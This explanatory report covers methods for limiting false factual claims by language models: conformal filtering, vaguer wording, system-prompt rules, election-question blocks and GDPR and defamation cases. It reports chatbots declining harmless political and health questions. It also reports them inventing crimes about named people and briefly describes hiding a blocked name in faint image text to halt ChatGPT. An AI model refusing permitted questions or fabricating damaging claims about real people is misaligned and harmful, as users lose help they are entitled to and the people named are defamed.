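One unnecessary detail can make an otherwise true claim false. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside our solar system, but such pictures had existed for nearly two decades. Without the words "very first", the claim would have been true.

In Goren and colleagues' method, the model splits its answer into atomic claims and states its confidence in each. For every claim rated below a chosen threshold, the model writes a series of vaguer versions and rates those too. A program picks the most specific version that meets the threshold, or drops the claim if none does. The model then combines the results into a new text.

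The team compared this with deleting the doubtful claims, using five models. They measured the share of false claims at different levels of retained information and combined the results into one error figure. Making claims vaguer lowered that figure by an average of 21 percent for biographies and 13 percent for LongFact, compared with deletion. For GPT-5.2's biographies, the reduction was 36 percent. Compared with asking the model to rewrite each doubtful claim in a single step, the reduction was only 7 or 8 percent. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from softening claims instead of deleting them, and less from writing a series of versions.

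### Deleting claims with a statistical guarantee

A confidence threshold of 80 percent doesn't mean that 80 percent of the surviving claims are true, because models misjudge their own confidence. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to choose a cutoff that delivers a stated level of reliability even so. Their method, conformal factuality, works as follows:

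1. Collect the model's answers to n calibration questions, split them into atomic claims and label each claim true or false.
2. Give every claim a confidence score, for example by counting how many of five other answers to the same question support it.
3. For each answer, find the highest score among its false claims. This is the answer's threshold, because keeping only claims that score above it would remove every error. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible threshold.
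4. Sort the n thresholds from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the error allowance and the brackets mean rounding up. This becomes the cutoff.
5. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above the cutoff, and have a model join them into prose.

With 99 calibration answers and an error allowance of 10 percent, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest threshold. The new answer also has a threshold, which is unknown because nobody has labelled that answer. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the thresholds are ranked together. There is therefore a 90 percent chance that it is among the lowest 90, in which case the cutoff is high enough to remove every false claim from the new answer.

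The guarantee holds even when the confidence scores are inaccurate, but inaccurate scores require a higher cutoff, which removes more true claims.

Suppose that the 90th smallest threshold is 0.70, and that the model writes this biography of an imaginary architect.

| Claim | Score | True? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was an architect | 0.97 | Yes | Kept |
| She worked in Lisbon | 0.88 | Yes | Kept |
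| She designed a maritime museum | 0.74 | Yes | Kept |
| She won a national prize in 1968 | 0.62 | Yes | Deleted |
| She was born on 12 May 1931 | 0.55 | No, on 3 June 1931 | Deleted |

A cutoff of 0.55 would have been enough for this answer. The stricter cutoff, needed because of other people's biographies, also removes the claims about the prize and the year of birth, although the model had the year right. The museum claim would have stayed in the answer even if it had been false. The guarantee allows false claims to remain in up to 10 percent of answers.

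The guarantee is that at least 90 percent of answers will contain no false claims, which is a much stricter standard than 90 percent of claims being true. Mohri and Hashimoto tested it on GPT-4, using 50 questions from each of three datasets and labelling the claims by hand. Only about a quarter of the original biographies were free of errors, and raising that share to 80 percent meant deleting about half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers from 78 to 93 percent.

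Some biographies lost more than others. The biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date of birth and some award nominations but kept an informative account of his career. The biography of the Colombian athlete Luis Guillermo Rivera lost all its claims, so the user got only an admission of uncertainty and advice to try a search engine.

### When the guarantee fails

The reasoning about the 100 places holds only if new questions and answers resemble the calibration set, a condition that statisticians call exchangeability. This condition can fail if a pharmacy calibrates a chatbot on questions about common drugs and then receives many about rare ones. It can also fail when the model is replaced by a new version, which makes different mistakes.

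Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the calibration claims differ from those in new answers. When they set the cutoff using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to a smaller model's answers, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The share dropped sharply when they replaced some of the true claims in new answers with plausible false ones. Putting similar falsehoods in the calibration set restored the guarantee but left far more answers empty. The guarantee also depends on similar calibration claims when models answer from memory, but the models in this study had reference texts, so the results don't show how large the drop would be without them.

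Even when the condition is met, the guarantee holds only on average. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* that filtered answers were much less likely to be error-free when their subjects were probably rare in the training data. A system could meet a 90 percent target overall by exceeding it for famous people and falling short for obscure ones, about whom readers are least able to notice a mistake.

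The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and a developer usually has just one. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, which used 25 labelled answers at a time, the share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With 99 examples and 10 percent of answers allowed to contain an error, the standard deviation due to the calibration set is about 3 points.

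The labels used to calibrate the filter can also be wrong. Checking hundreds of claims by hand is slow, so many researchers use a language model instead. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) acknowledges that systematic errors by such a checker can prevent the filter from meeting its target. For example, if the checker labels a common misconception as true, the filter is not calibrated to remove it.

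#### Keeping more of the answer

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success under the original definition. Chen and colleagues therefore also reported how many answers keep at least one claim and how many keep enough to answer the question. They found that filtered answers were often of little use when the target was high.

Cherian and colleagues give the example of a short answer that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote about how often people need a shingles vaccine. A 90 percent guarantee that the remaining text contained no errors required deleting nearly all of it. Their alternative method lets the guarantee vary from question to question so that most answers keep at least 70 percent of their claims. It kept almost the whole vaccine answer, with a guarantee of 63 percent. The chance that the answer contains an error may therefore be as high as 37 percent, which is a lot for medical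 advice. The percentage has to appear next to the answer, or the user will not know that the guarantee is weaker.

Better confidence scores avoid this compromise. Cherian and colleagues raised the average share of claims kept from 24 to 39 percent, at the same 90 percent target, by learning how best to combine four existing scores. Chen and colleagues found that small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim worked at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. This method can't be used for answers from memory, because there is no text to compare the claim with.

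Deleting individual claims can also break an argument, because a later step in a calculation makes no sense without the step it depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to require that the remaining claims be coherent as well as true.

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) combines the statistical approach with vaguer wording. The researchers sample 100 answers to a question, start with the most common one and gradually add those closest to it. For each larger group, a model writes a claim broad enough to cover every answer in it. They use labelled examples to determine how large the group must be to reach a target accuracy. In tests on SimpleQA and on real search queries, accuracy stayed within the guaranteed range.

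Jiang and colleagues also trained a model on the results to rewrite claims for a requested level of confidence. The model left the founding of the United States at 4 July 1776 at every level shown. At a medium level, it changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "in the year 1994". At a higher level, it wrote that he was born on "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which is useless. They report that their method made a small model more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, but the comparison is uneven because the small model could earn full marks with vague answers.

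Goren and colleagues use labelled examples to limit the share of claims that are false, instead of the share of answers that contain a false claim. A biography with one false claim out of 50 fails Mohri and Hashimoto's test but has an error rate of only 2 percent. Goren and colleagues' standard is looser, so it leaves the reader with more of a long answer, and it suits uses where one wrong detail does little harm.

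### Models trained to hold few facts

A developer could also try to prevent answers from memory by keeping facts out of the weights. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. The model can still learn grammar and reasoning from a sentence about PERSON184, but it can't connect what the sentence describes with a real person. When someone uses the model, software replaces the names in the question and any supplied document with placeholders, then restores the names in the answer.

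For each such model, the team trained an ordinary one of the same design on the original text. In the largest pair, with 3 billion parameters, the ordinary model answered 40.3 percent of one set of factual questions correctly without a document, compared with 3.8 percent for the other model. On a second set, the figures were 39.7 and 1.9 percent. Some of this gap follows from the set-up, because no model could say where PERSON1 was born if the software had hidden the name. The test also recorded only how often the model was right, so it doesn't show that the model stopped guessing. The training text still contained dates and numbers, so the model could have learned what a plausible date or number looks like.

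The benefits appeared when the models had documents to read. With passages from Wikipedia, a knowledgeless model scored 63.4 percent on trivia questions, compared with 52.8 percent for the ordinary model. It also declined more questions, 17 percent against 10. In the longest training run, its calibration error was 0.076 and its AUROC 0.806, compared with 0.104 and 0.768 for the ordinary model. Cohen and colleagues supplied the relevant text when they measured calibration error and AUROC, so these figures do not measure confidence in answers from memory.

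The approach is far from a usable product. The models had at most 3 billion parameters and were trained on at most 20 billion tokens of text, a tiny amount by commercial standards. A related approach uses a form of retrieval, in which the model looks up the facts it doesn't store. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes moving facts about people, places and other entities into a database during training. In *Co-LMLM* (2026), Feldman, Zhao and colleagues trained a model with only 360 million parameters to copy facts from such a database, and it performed about as well as GPT-4o mini on a checked version of SimpleQA.

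### Writing only from a list of approved claims

A developer can tell a model to write only from a set of claims that someone has already checked. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) tests whether models can do this, using about 1,200 writing tasks. In the "full" version, the text must include every claim in the set and no others, while in the "partial" version, the model may choose which claims to use but still can't add any. The models still added some unsupported claims.

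Most of the filters end with a model turning the surviving claims into prose. Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee for the finished text assumes that this step adds and removes nothing. If the model puts back a birth date that the filter had deleted, the guarantee no longer applies. Showing the list of claims next to the prose, as they suggest, would let a reader check for such changes.

### Choosing between the methods

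| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating what repeated answers share | Nothing | Several runs per question, or extra training | Precision |
| Making doubtful claims vaguer | Nothing by itself; with calibration, a limit on errors | A confidence score for each claim; labelled examples for the limit | Precision, and some whole claims |
| Conformal factuality | A chosen share of answers with no false claim, on average and for similar questions | Labelled examples and a confidence score for each claim | Whole claims, many of them true, and sometimes the entire answer |
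| Knowledgeless models | Nothing | Training from scratch, and a document for each question | Almost every answer from memory |
| A list of approved claims | Nothing, since models still add claims | Someone to check the list | Everything not on the list |

Any method that relies on agreement or stated confidence, including semantic entropy, can miss an error that the model repeats every time. Conformal factuality can compensate for such errors by raising the cutoff, but only if they are common enough in the calibration set, and the higher cutoff also removes many true claims.

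For dates, places and quantities, a vaguer claim is usually better than none, because it keeps the part that is likely to be correct. Invented references are safer to delete, because replacing a nonexistent court case with "a federal appeals court has ruled" makes the error harder to find and no less misleading. Readers should also know when a claim has been removed or made vaguer. Someone who sees only the filtered biography of the architect can't tell whether the algorithm removed her date of birth because the model's confidence was low or the model never included it. Goren and colleagues recommend telling users when a system has made claims vaguer, at least where mistakes have serious consequences.

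## Written instructions and subject blocks that limit what a model states

Written rules take less work to set up than filters because they need no confidence scores or labelled answers. A provider can tell the model to round uncertain numbers, or never to state some kinds of number from memory. The model then has to apply the rule itself, with whatever ability it has to detect its own uncertainty. Providers have also blocked questions altogether on a few subjects, most visibly elections.

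Some of these rules are in public documents that companies use to train and test their models, and others are in system prompts. According to Willison, Anthropic is the only major AI company that publishes the system prompts for its chat products. Copies of other companies' prompts circulate online, but outsiders can't confirm that they are genuine or complete, so they are at best hints about what to test.

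### OpenAI's rules on errors and uncertainty

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI released a new version of its *Model Spec*. The company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says the document is now organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The update also drops much of the detailed style guidance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. Because the versions are similar, the October 2025 one, which has detailed rules on uncertainty, is probably still a fair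 guide to what OpenAI wants, although some of the wording may have changed.

The Model Spec gives each rule a level of authority. Developers and users can't override the rules at the highest levels, which are mostly prohibitions, such as the one on helping to build weapons. Most other rules are defaults. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reviews the February 2025 version, in which three rules that affect factual claims each had a different level.

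| Rule | Level | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Give information on law, medicine and finance without giving regulated advice | Developer | A developer, explicitly |
| Avoid factual errors | User | A developer or user, explicitly |
| Express uncertainty | Guideline | A developer or user, explicitly or through context |

A company that makes software for doctors could therefore lift the first restriction, but a patient using ChatGPT could not. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness is a user-level default so that it can't drift unnoticed. A user who wants a different factual stance has to ask for it openly.

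The rule on uncertainty is the easiest of the three to override. If a user asks for one-word answers in a quiz, a model could reasonably leave out its hedges. The rule against factual errors would still apply, but a guess and a well-known fact would look the same to the user.

#### When to hedge and when to stay silent

Under the uncertainty rule, the model should mention uncertainty whenever it would, or should, change what the user does. The model should be more cautious when an error could cost money or cause injury. OpenAI (2025) also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

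This ranking gives an order but no thresholds, which depend on how much better or worse each outcome is. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −1 points, and the model has probability p of being right. The average scores are

confident answer: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

hedged answer: 0.8p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.3p − 0.5

With these values, the model should give no answer when p is below about 38 percent, hedge between 38 and 71 percent, and answer without hedging above that. If the penalty for an error is three times as large, the two thresholds rise to about 65 and 88 percent. Both sets of values fit OpenAI's ranking, so the model has to estimate how much an error would matter.

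Under a separate rule, the model should express uncertain numbers with round figures, words such as "about", or a range. In OpenAI's example, a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age. "Over 100" and "100-150" are acceptable, and "127" is a violation. Ellinger and Groh trained models to make the same substitution, but under this rule the model decides without any measurement of how often its exact figures are right.

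Another pair of examples concerns MD5 hashes, fixed-length strings that a program computes from a piece of text. Nobody can guess one, so a model without a tool can give the right hash only if it has memorised it. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, and the model may state it without a caveat. OpenAI counts adding "If I remember correctly" to the right hash as a minor fault. For the word "gremlin", the model should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool, and a wrong hash is a violation even if the model adds "I believe". Following these examples requires a model to tell a string it has memorised from one it is making up. Models can only partly do this, and it is probably easier for hashes than for dates or names, where a plausible guess is sometimes right.

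The model should express doubt in ordinary phrases, such as "I think" or "It might be", and give percentages only when someone asks for them. Readers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues understood such phrases well. A user who wants to act only on answers with at least 90 percent confidence, for example, has to request the number.

OpenAI says its models don't yet follow all of its Model Spec. The document usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what current models do. Training can also lag behind changes to the text, accidentally teach something inconsistent with it, or produce behaviour that doesn't carry over to unfamiliar situations. OpenAI says some behaviours, including calibrated expression of uncertainty, may need their own training techniques. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of test scenarios for measuring how well models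 comply. OpenAI reports broad improvement from one model to the next, though it says a small part of this comes from judging older models by newer rules.

### Anthropic's constitution and system prompts

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should make calibrated claims and avoid deliberate vagueness, and Askell and Carlsmith count needless caveats among the failures of excessive caution. Claude would therefore also break the rules by hedging everything. Even when a business has told Claude to decline certain questions, Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

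The system prompts add more specific rules. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes the most recent one published for that model, dated 9 November 2026. It gives the model's reliable knowledge cutoff as the end of May 2026 and tells Claude to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to someone today. When asked something like who currently holds an office, Claude should give its latest information, say that it may be out of date and suggest web search. If a user mentions an event after the cutoff, Claude "neither confirms nor denies" it unless it can search.

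ChatGPT's denial that the United States had captured Nicolás Maduro would have broken this last rule. But the rule works only if the model recognises that a claim concerns the period after its cutoff, and nothing in a question about blood lead limits indicates this.

A prompt for another model, dated 1 September in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), goes further. If Claude can't verify a web address, identifier, figure, name or fact, it should say so when stating it. If it has no real basis for one, it "says it doesn't know rather than guessing". The same passage forbids Claude to call users by a name worked out from an email address or username, because a name is a claim about who someone is.

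Taken literally, the first sentence would apply to almost everything in an answer from memory, since a model without search can't verify even the capital of Australia. Claude presumably has to reserve the warning for details it doubts, which again requires it to judge its own knowledge. The same prompt also includes an instruction to keep disclaimers brief, which discourages extensive warnings. The November prompt for Opus 5 has neither sentence. Under that prompt, Claude only has to say when it isn't certain that something it recalls is true and relevant.

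The rule for questions about Anthropic's own products is stricter. The Opus 5 prompt lists the current models and apps, then states that Claude's product knowledge ends there. If asked about prices or message limits, Claude should say that it doesn't know and give the address of the support site. It may well have learned a price in training, but Anthropic changes such details often, and a wrong price from its own chatbot would be embarrassing and easy to avoid. Claude can apply this rule as reliably as it can recognise the listed subjects, because it doesn't have to judge how confident it is.

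Anthropic says the prompts it publishes for current models are one version, used in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions for chats with search turned on. Willison reports that in practice, other blocks follow the core prompt, depending on which features are active, and these include guidelines on web search and citation. The rules for when Claude searches before stating a present-day fact are therefore mostly unpublished. One published instruction, which Willison found in the prompt for Opus 4.7, told Claude to try a tool such as search before asking the user for missing information.

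### Numbers that Claude should not give

The Opus 5 prompt of 30 October 2026 added a rule about over-the-counter medicines for children; the 24 July version had nothing like it. The dose of these medicines depends on the child's weight and the exact product. Under the rule, Claude asks for the child's age and weight if the user gives neither. It then searches for the product's label, checks it against an official copy and reports the dose printed there. If it can't search or can't find the label, it "doesn't give a number from memory" and sends the user to the dosing chart on the label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

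Few written rules restrict answers from memory as directly as this one. It applies even when the model is confident, which avoids the problem of overconfidence but also withholds doses that the model would have got right. That loss is fairly small here, because a parent about to give the medicine usually has the label at hand. In chats without search, the model can't give a dose at all unless the user supplies the label.

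The rule is also limited to users who explicitly say the medicine is for a child and who aren't health professionals asking for work. It doesn't cover someone who asks for the dose for a body weight of 12 kilograms without mentioning a child, even though the patient is almost certainly one. The prompt has no equivalent rule for adults' medicines.

Anthropic has a similar rule on diet, but for a different purpose. When a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should give "no specific numbers, targets, or step-by-step plans" on nutrition, diet or exercise for the rest of the conversation. The stated reason is that such details could trigger or encourage disordered tendencies, even when Claude means them to support healthier goals. According to Willison, the rule first appeared with Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 prompts also contain it.

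Finding a medicine's label lifts the restriction on children's doses, but the diet rule forbids giving a calorie count even if it comes from an accurate food label. The diet rule can also lead to a different kind of error, because Claude has to judge from a few messages whether someone has a problem with eating. If it wrongly decides that an endurance athlete does, it withholds correct figures from someone who needs them. If it misses the signs in someone who is ill, the accurate figures it gives can harm them.

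The Fable 5.1 prompt treats illegal drugs in much the same way. Claude should explain dangerous interactions and the signs of an overdose, because that can save a life, but give no specific protocol for dosing, timing or combinations. It can name drug harm-reduction websites instead. A wrong dose recalled from memory would be dangerous here too, so the rule also guards against that error, as a side effect.

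### Blocks on election questions

Providers have several reasons to be cautious about election questions. A wrong deadline can keep someone from voting, the details differ from place to place and change after a model's cutoff, and any hint of favouritism damages the company. In December 2023 Google announced that it would restrict the election questions its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, would answer. Users who asked a restricted question got a message that the chatbot was still learning how to answer it, with a suggestion to try Google Search.

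OpenAI and Anthropic chose to direct people with voting questions to other sources. In January 2024 OpenAI said that ChatGPT would send Americans with certain practical questions, such as where to vote, to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials. The next month Anthropic announced that it would try out a pop-up for American users who asked Claude for voting information. The pop-up linked to TurboVote, a service of the nonpartisan organisation Democracy Works. Anthropic explained that it was doing this because Claude wasn't trained often enough to provide real-time information about particular elections. A pop-up addresses this cutoff problem by supplying a better source. Unlike a refusal, it doesn't stop the chatbot from answering, so a wrong answer can appear next to the correct link.

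Blocks are hard to confine to the questions that prompted them. TechCrunch found in March 2025, months after the American presidential election, that Gemini still declined many political questions that rival chatbots answered. Sometimes it did not name the president and vice president, which any encyclopedia would list. Users could not tell whether the model lacked the answer or a filter had blocked it.

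Anthropic's recent prompts allow much more. The Opus 5 prompt of 30 October 2026, four days before the midterm elections, tells Claude to describe politicians' positions and records and to treat every side with the same effort and tone. The version of 9 November adds a paragraph on helping people decide how to vote. Claude may organise the choices around what a user cares about and name a candidate who matches those views. It should not name a party, fill out a ballot, or infer a vote from someone's personal characteristics. Both versions have detailed rules about fairness but no specific rule about polling places or registration deadlines, so only the general advice about outdated information covers these.

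NPR's November 2026 article *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* described a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of the chatbots' answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7 percent.

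Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used its developer interface. The objection is reasonable, since the system prompts in Claude's apps don't apply there. But the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, the safeguards in the consumer product made little difference to the accuracy of the answers, although a user might still have seen a link to an official source. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers. The published percentages don't distinguish errors of memory from errors made after a search.

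### Whether cautionary instructions reduce errors

The clearest trial of a cautionary prompt comes from medicine. Omar and colleagues (2025, *Communications Medicine*) wrote 300 short descriptions of imaginary patients, each including one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. They gave the cases to six models and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail as if it were real.

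With ordinary settings, the models did so 66 percent of the time on average. A prompt that told them to rely on clinically validated information and acknowledge uncertainty lowered this to 44 percent. GPT-4o, the best of the six, went from 53 to 23 percent. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable next token, did not significantly lower the rate.

The few added sentences took almost no effort to add, but they removed only a third of the errors. The result applies only indirectly to answers from memory because the user supplied the false detail. In that way, the test is closer to the question about a bookshop that doesn't exist than to the one about coal coke. A prompt that makes a model suspicious of fake tests might also make it suspicious of rare but genuine ones, but these figures wouldn't show that because the researchers scored only how models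 handled the invented details. Current models may also respond quite differently from those of 2025.

In newer experiments by Kalai and colleagues on plain factual questions, stating a penalty for errors likewise made models more cautious, but not cautious enough when the penalty was large. An instruction can also make a model less cautious, as happened when GPT-5-mini nearly stopped abstaining. A developer who writes "always give the user an answer" into a system prompt may therefore unintentionally undo much of a model's trained caution.

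The model seems to matter more than the wording of the prompt. Every model tested on AA-Omniscience is invited to admit ignorance in the same words, yet at launch Claude 4.5 Haiku usually abstained when it lacked the right answer and GPT-5 rarely did. Training can also achieve more than a prompt, as it did for Wei and colleagues' Llama model.

Companies use prompts to fix faults between training runs. In its safety report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes some regressions in how the models responded to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and says that updating its chat product's system prompt largely fixed them. This is the company's own assessment, and behavior in sensitive conversations may be easier to steer with a prompt than factual accuracy. Developers who use a model through the API also don't get such fixes unless they write similar instructions themselves.

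More rules don't always help. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that the company shortened the instructions for its programming tool because its newest models work better with fewer of them. Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic said that examples tend to constrain these models, and that the company now prefers context to hard prohibitions. This makes sense for programming style, but a ban on stating a child's dose from memory is different because the company wants the same behaviour every time. The Opus 5 chat prompt gained rules on medicines and voting over the same autumn.

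### Refusals, disclaimers and outdated rules

A rule that prevents errors or harm also blocks some correct, harmless answers. Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. Anthropic reports very low rates of it for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on harmless prompts related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Those rates exclude the separate filters around Fable 5, which were a bigger obstacle for some users because they passed many ordinary biology questions to a less capable model.

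In August 2026 Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards, which switch some questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the update cut these switches by about 85 percent in the company's tests, so most of the earlier switches were on questions that Anthropic no longer thinks need diverting. Users should notice the difference on everyday questions, such as how to interpret laboratory results or understand symptoms. A switch is milder than a refusal because the user still gets an answer. But a less capable model has usually stored fewer facts, so a filter meant to prevent dangerous answers can make harmless answers from memory less reliable.

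Outsiders have only begun to measure how subject blocks affect harmless questions. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model*, examined how Fable 5's safety filter treated health questions from the public just after the model's launch. They point out that checks on medical chatbots look for unsafe answers but not for harmless questions that go unanswered. A company that hears mainly about unsafe answers has reason to make its rules stricter than users would want.

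Disclaimers do less harm per answer, but they appear far more often. Anthropic's prompts tell Claude to note, on legal and financial questions, that it isn't a lawyer or financial adviser. The sentence is true and may protect the company, but it doesn't help readers judge whether a particular answer is right, because Claude adds it to good and bad answers alike. Readers can adjust their trust when some answers sound surer than others, but this notice is the same every time. ChatGPT has long shown a line under its chat window saying that it can make mistakes. Lawyers still filed invented cases, which suggests that many users stop noticing such a line, though we can't tell from this how many would have erred without it.

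Written rules go out of date, just as facts in a model's weights do. The line about the US president that Anthropic removed in April 2026 is one example. Another is the Fable 5.1 prompt of 1 September, which describes that model as the most advanced Claude available to the public. That stopped being true when Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. Anthropic updated the list of models in the Opus 5 prompt the same day, but that prompt still describes Fable's switching between models as "very recent", five months after it began. It also quotes a statement that the filters act in less than 5 percent of sessions, a figure from before the August update. Claude may repeat this figure to a user who asks, and has little reason from its own knowledge to doubt it.

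An outdated rule can restrict a model too much as well as misinform it. The Fable 5.1 prompt lets Claude reproduce poems and song lyrics first published before 1929, and tells it to decline when it is unsure of the date. American copyright on published works of that era lasts 95 years, so by 2026 works from 1929 and 1930 were also out of copyright. Anthropic may have chosen an early cutoff to leave a margin for error. Claude still has to recall a song's publication year to apply the rule, and it is likely to get the year wrong if the song is obscure.

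## What the law says about false statements by a model

Few laws deal specifically with false statements by language models, so someone who objects to such a statement usually has to rely on older rules. Data protection law covers information about living people, defamation law covers damage to a reputation, and negligence or consumer law can cover a business whose chatbot misleads a customer. These rules differ on whether the provider must be at fault and whether a warning to users protects it. In several recent cases the model was summarising search results, so the rulings only partly apply to answers from memory.

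### Accuracy under data protection law

The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep the personal data they process accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. Article 16 adds a right to rectification, which lets people demand that organisations correct false data about them.

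The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has used these rules in two complaints against OpenAI. It filed one in Austria in April 2024 because ChatGPT gave a wrong birthday for noyb's founder, according to IAPP's *GDPR complaint filed over alleged AI chatbot 'hallucination'* (2024). OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block it on certain prompts, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025).

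The other complaint, which noyb sent to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, concerned a much more serious falsehood. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it replied that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. ChatGPT had invented the crimes, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, and suggested a fine.

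OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since gained online search. noyb agrees that the chatbot stopped producing the story once it began looking people up on the web. But noyb argues that the false data may still be inside the model, and that the GDPR applies to data a company holds even if the company doesn't show it.

This argument assumes that the model stored the story. The model may instead have guessed, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three birthdays for Adam Kalai. In that case the weights contain a tendency to fill gaps but no false record to erase. Regulators have also taken different views on whether models store personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models don't, so people's rights apply to a product's inputs and outputs. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings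 together the national authorities, said regulators must assess each model individually. Either way, the answer Holmen saw was about an identifiable person, so the dispute mainly affects what OpenAI would have to fix.

OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but this warning probably does not satisfy the GDPR's accuracy principle. In a preliminary report in May 2024, a task force of the European Data Protection Board wrote that such warnings are helpful but not enough. The report did not decide any complaint.

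### Why providers block names

Someone can correct a birth date in a database by changing one entry, but a model has no such entry, because the weights that help it produce one fact also help it produce many others. A developer can train the model further on the right date, but it may then give the right date for one wording of the question and the old date for another. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues found that methods for editing single facts often failed to change related facts to match. If an edit changes the model's answer about who someone's father is, for example, its answer about the person's siblings should change too.

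Blocking a name is much easier. A program outside the model checks the reply for a string of letters and blocks the reply if it appears. This doesn't require working out which statements about the person are true.

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message when it tried to write the name "David Mayer". Ars Technica reported that several other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. ChatGPT had falsely said that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison over a bribery scandal in which he was the whistleblower. It had also invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley, an American law professor. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it soon unblocked that name.

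The block affected everyone with the same name. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. The block also removed true statements along with false ones, so users couldn't ask about Turley's published work. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside showed that someone could stop ChatGPT on purpose by hiding a blocked name in faint text in an image. A filter that only looks for a name would also miss a false claim that refers to a person only as "the mayor".

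In late October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that its small open model Gemma had invented a rape accusation against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, but kept it available to developers. The company said it had never intended Gemma for factual questions from consumers. The removal took Gemma away from the people most likely to believe its answers without checking them, but also from people who were using it for other purposes.

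Search is a less drastic remedy than a block or a withdrawal, and it seems to have worked for Holmen. But search summaries have led to several of the main defamation cases.

### Defamation by an answer from memory

A defamatory statement is a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation and reaches at least one other person. In the United States, a private person usually has to show that the defendant was negligent. Public figures have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

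| Case | Where the false statement came from | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | Memory | OpenAI won without a trial, May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | Unclear | Judge refused to dismiss the case, July 2026 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | Search summary | Federal judge returned the case to state court, January 2026 |
| Keene v. Google, Illinois | Search summary | Keene amended his complaint, October 2026 |
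| Publishers v. Google, Munich | Search summary | Interim injunction, May 2026; Google said it would appeal |

*Walters* is the clearest case about an answer that a model gave from memory. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint and asked for a summary. ChatGPT could not open the link but eventually produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the real complaint, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group.

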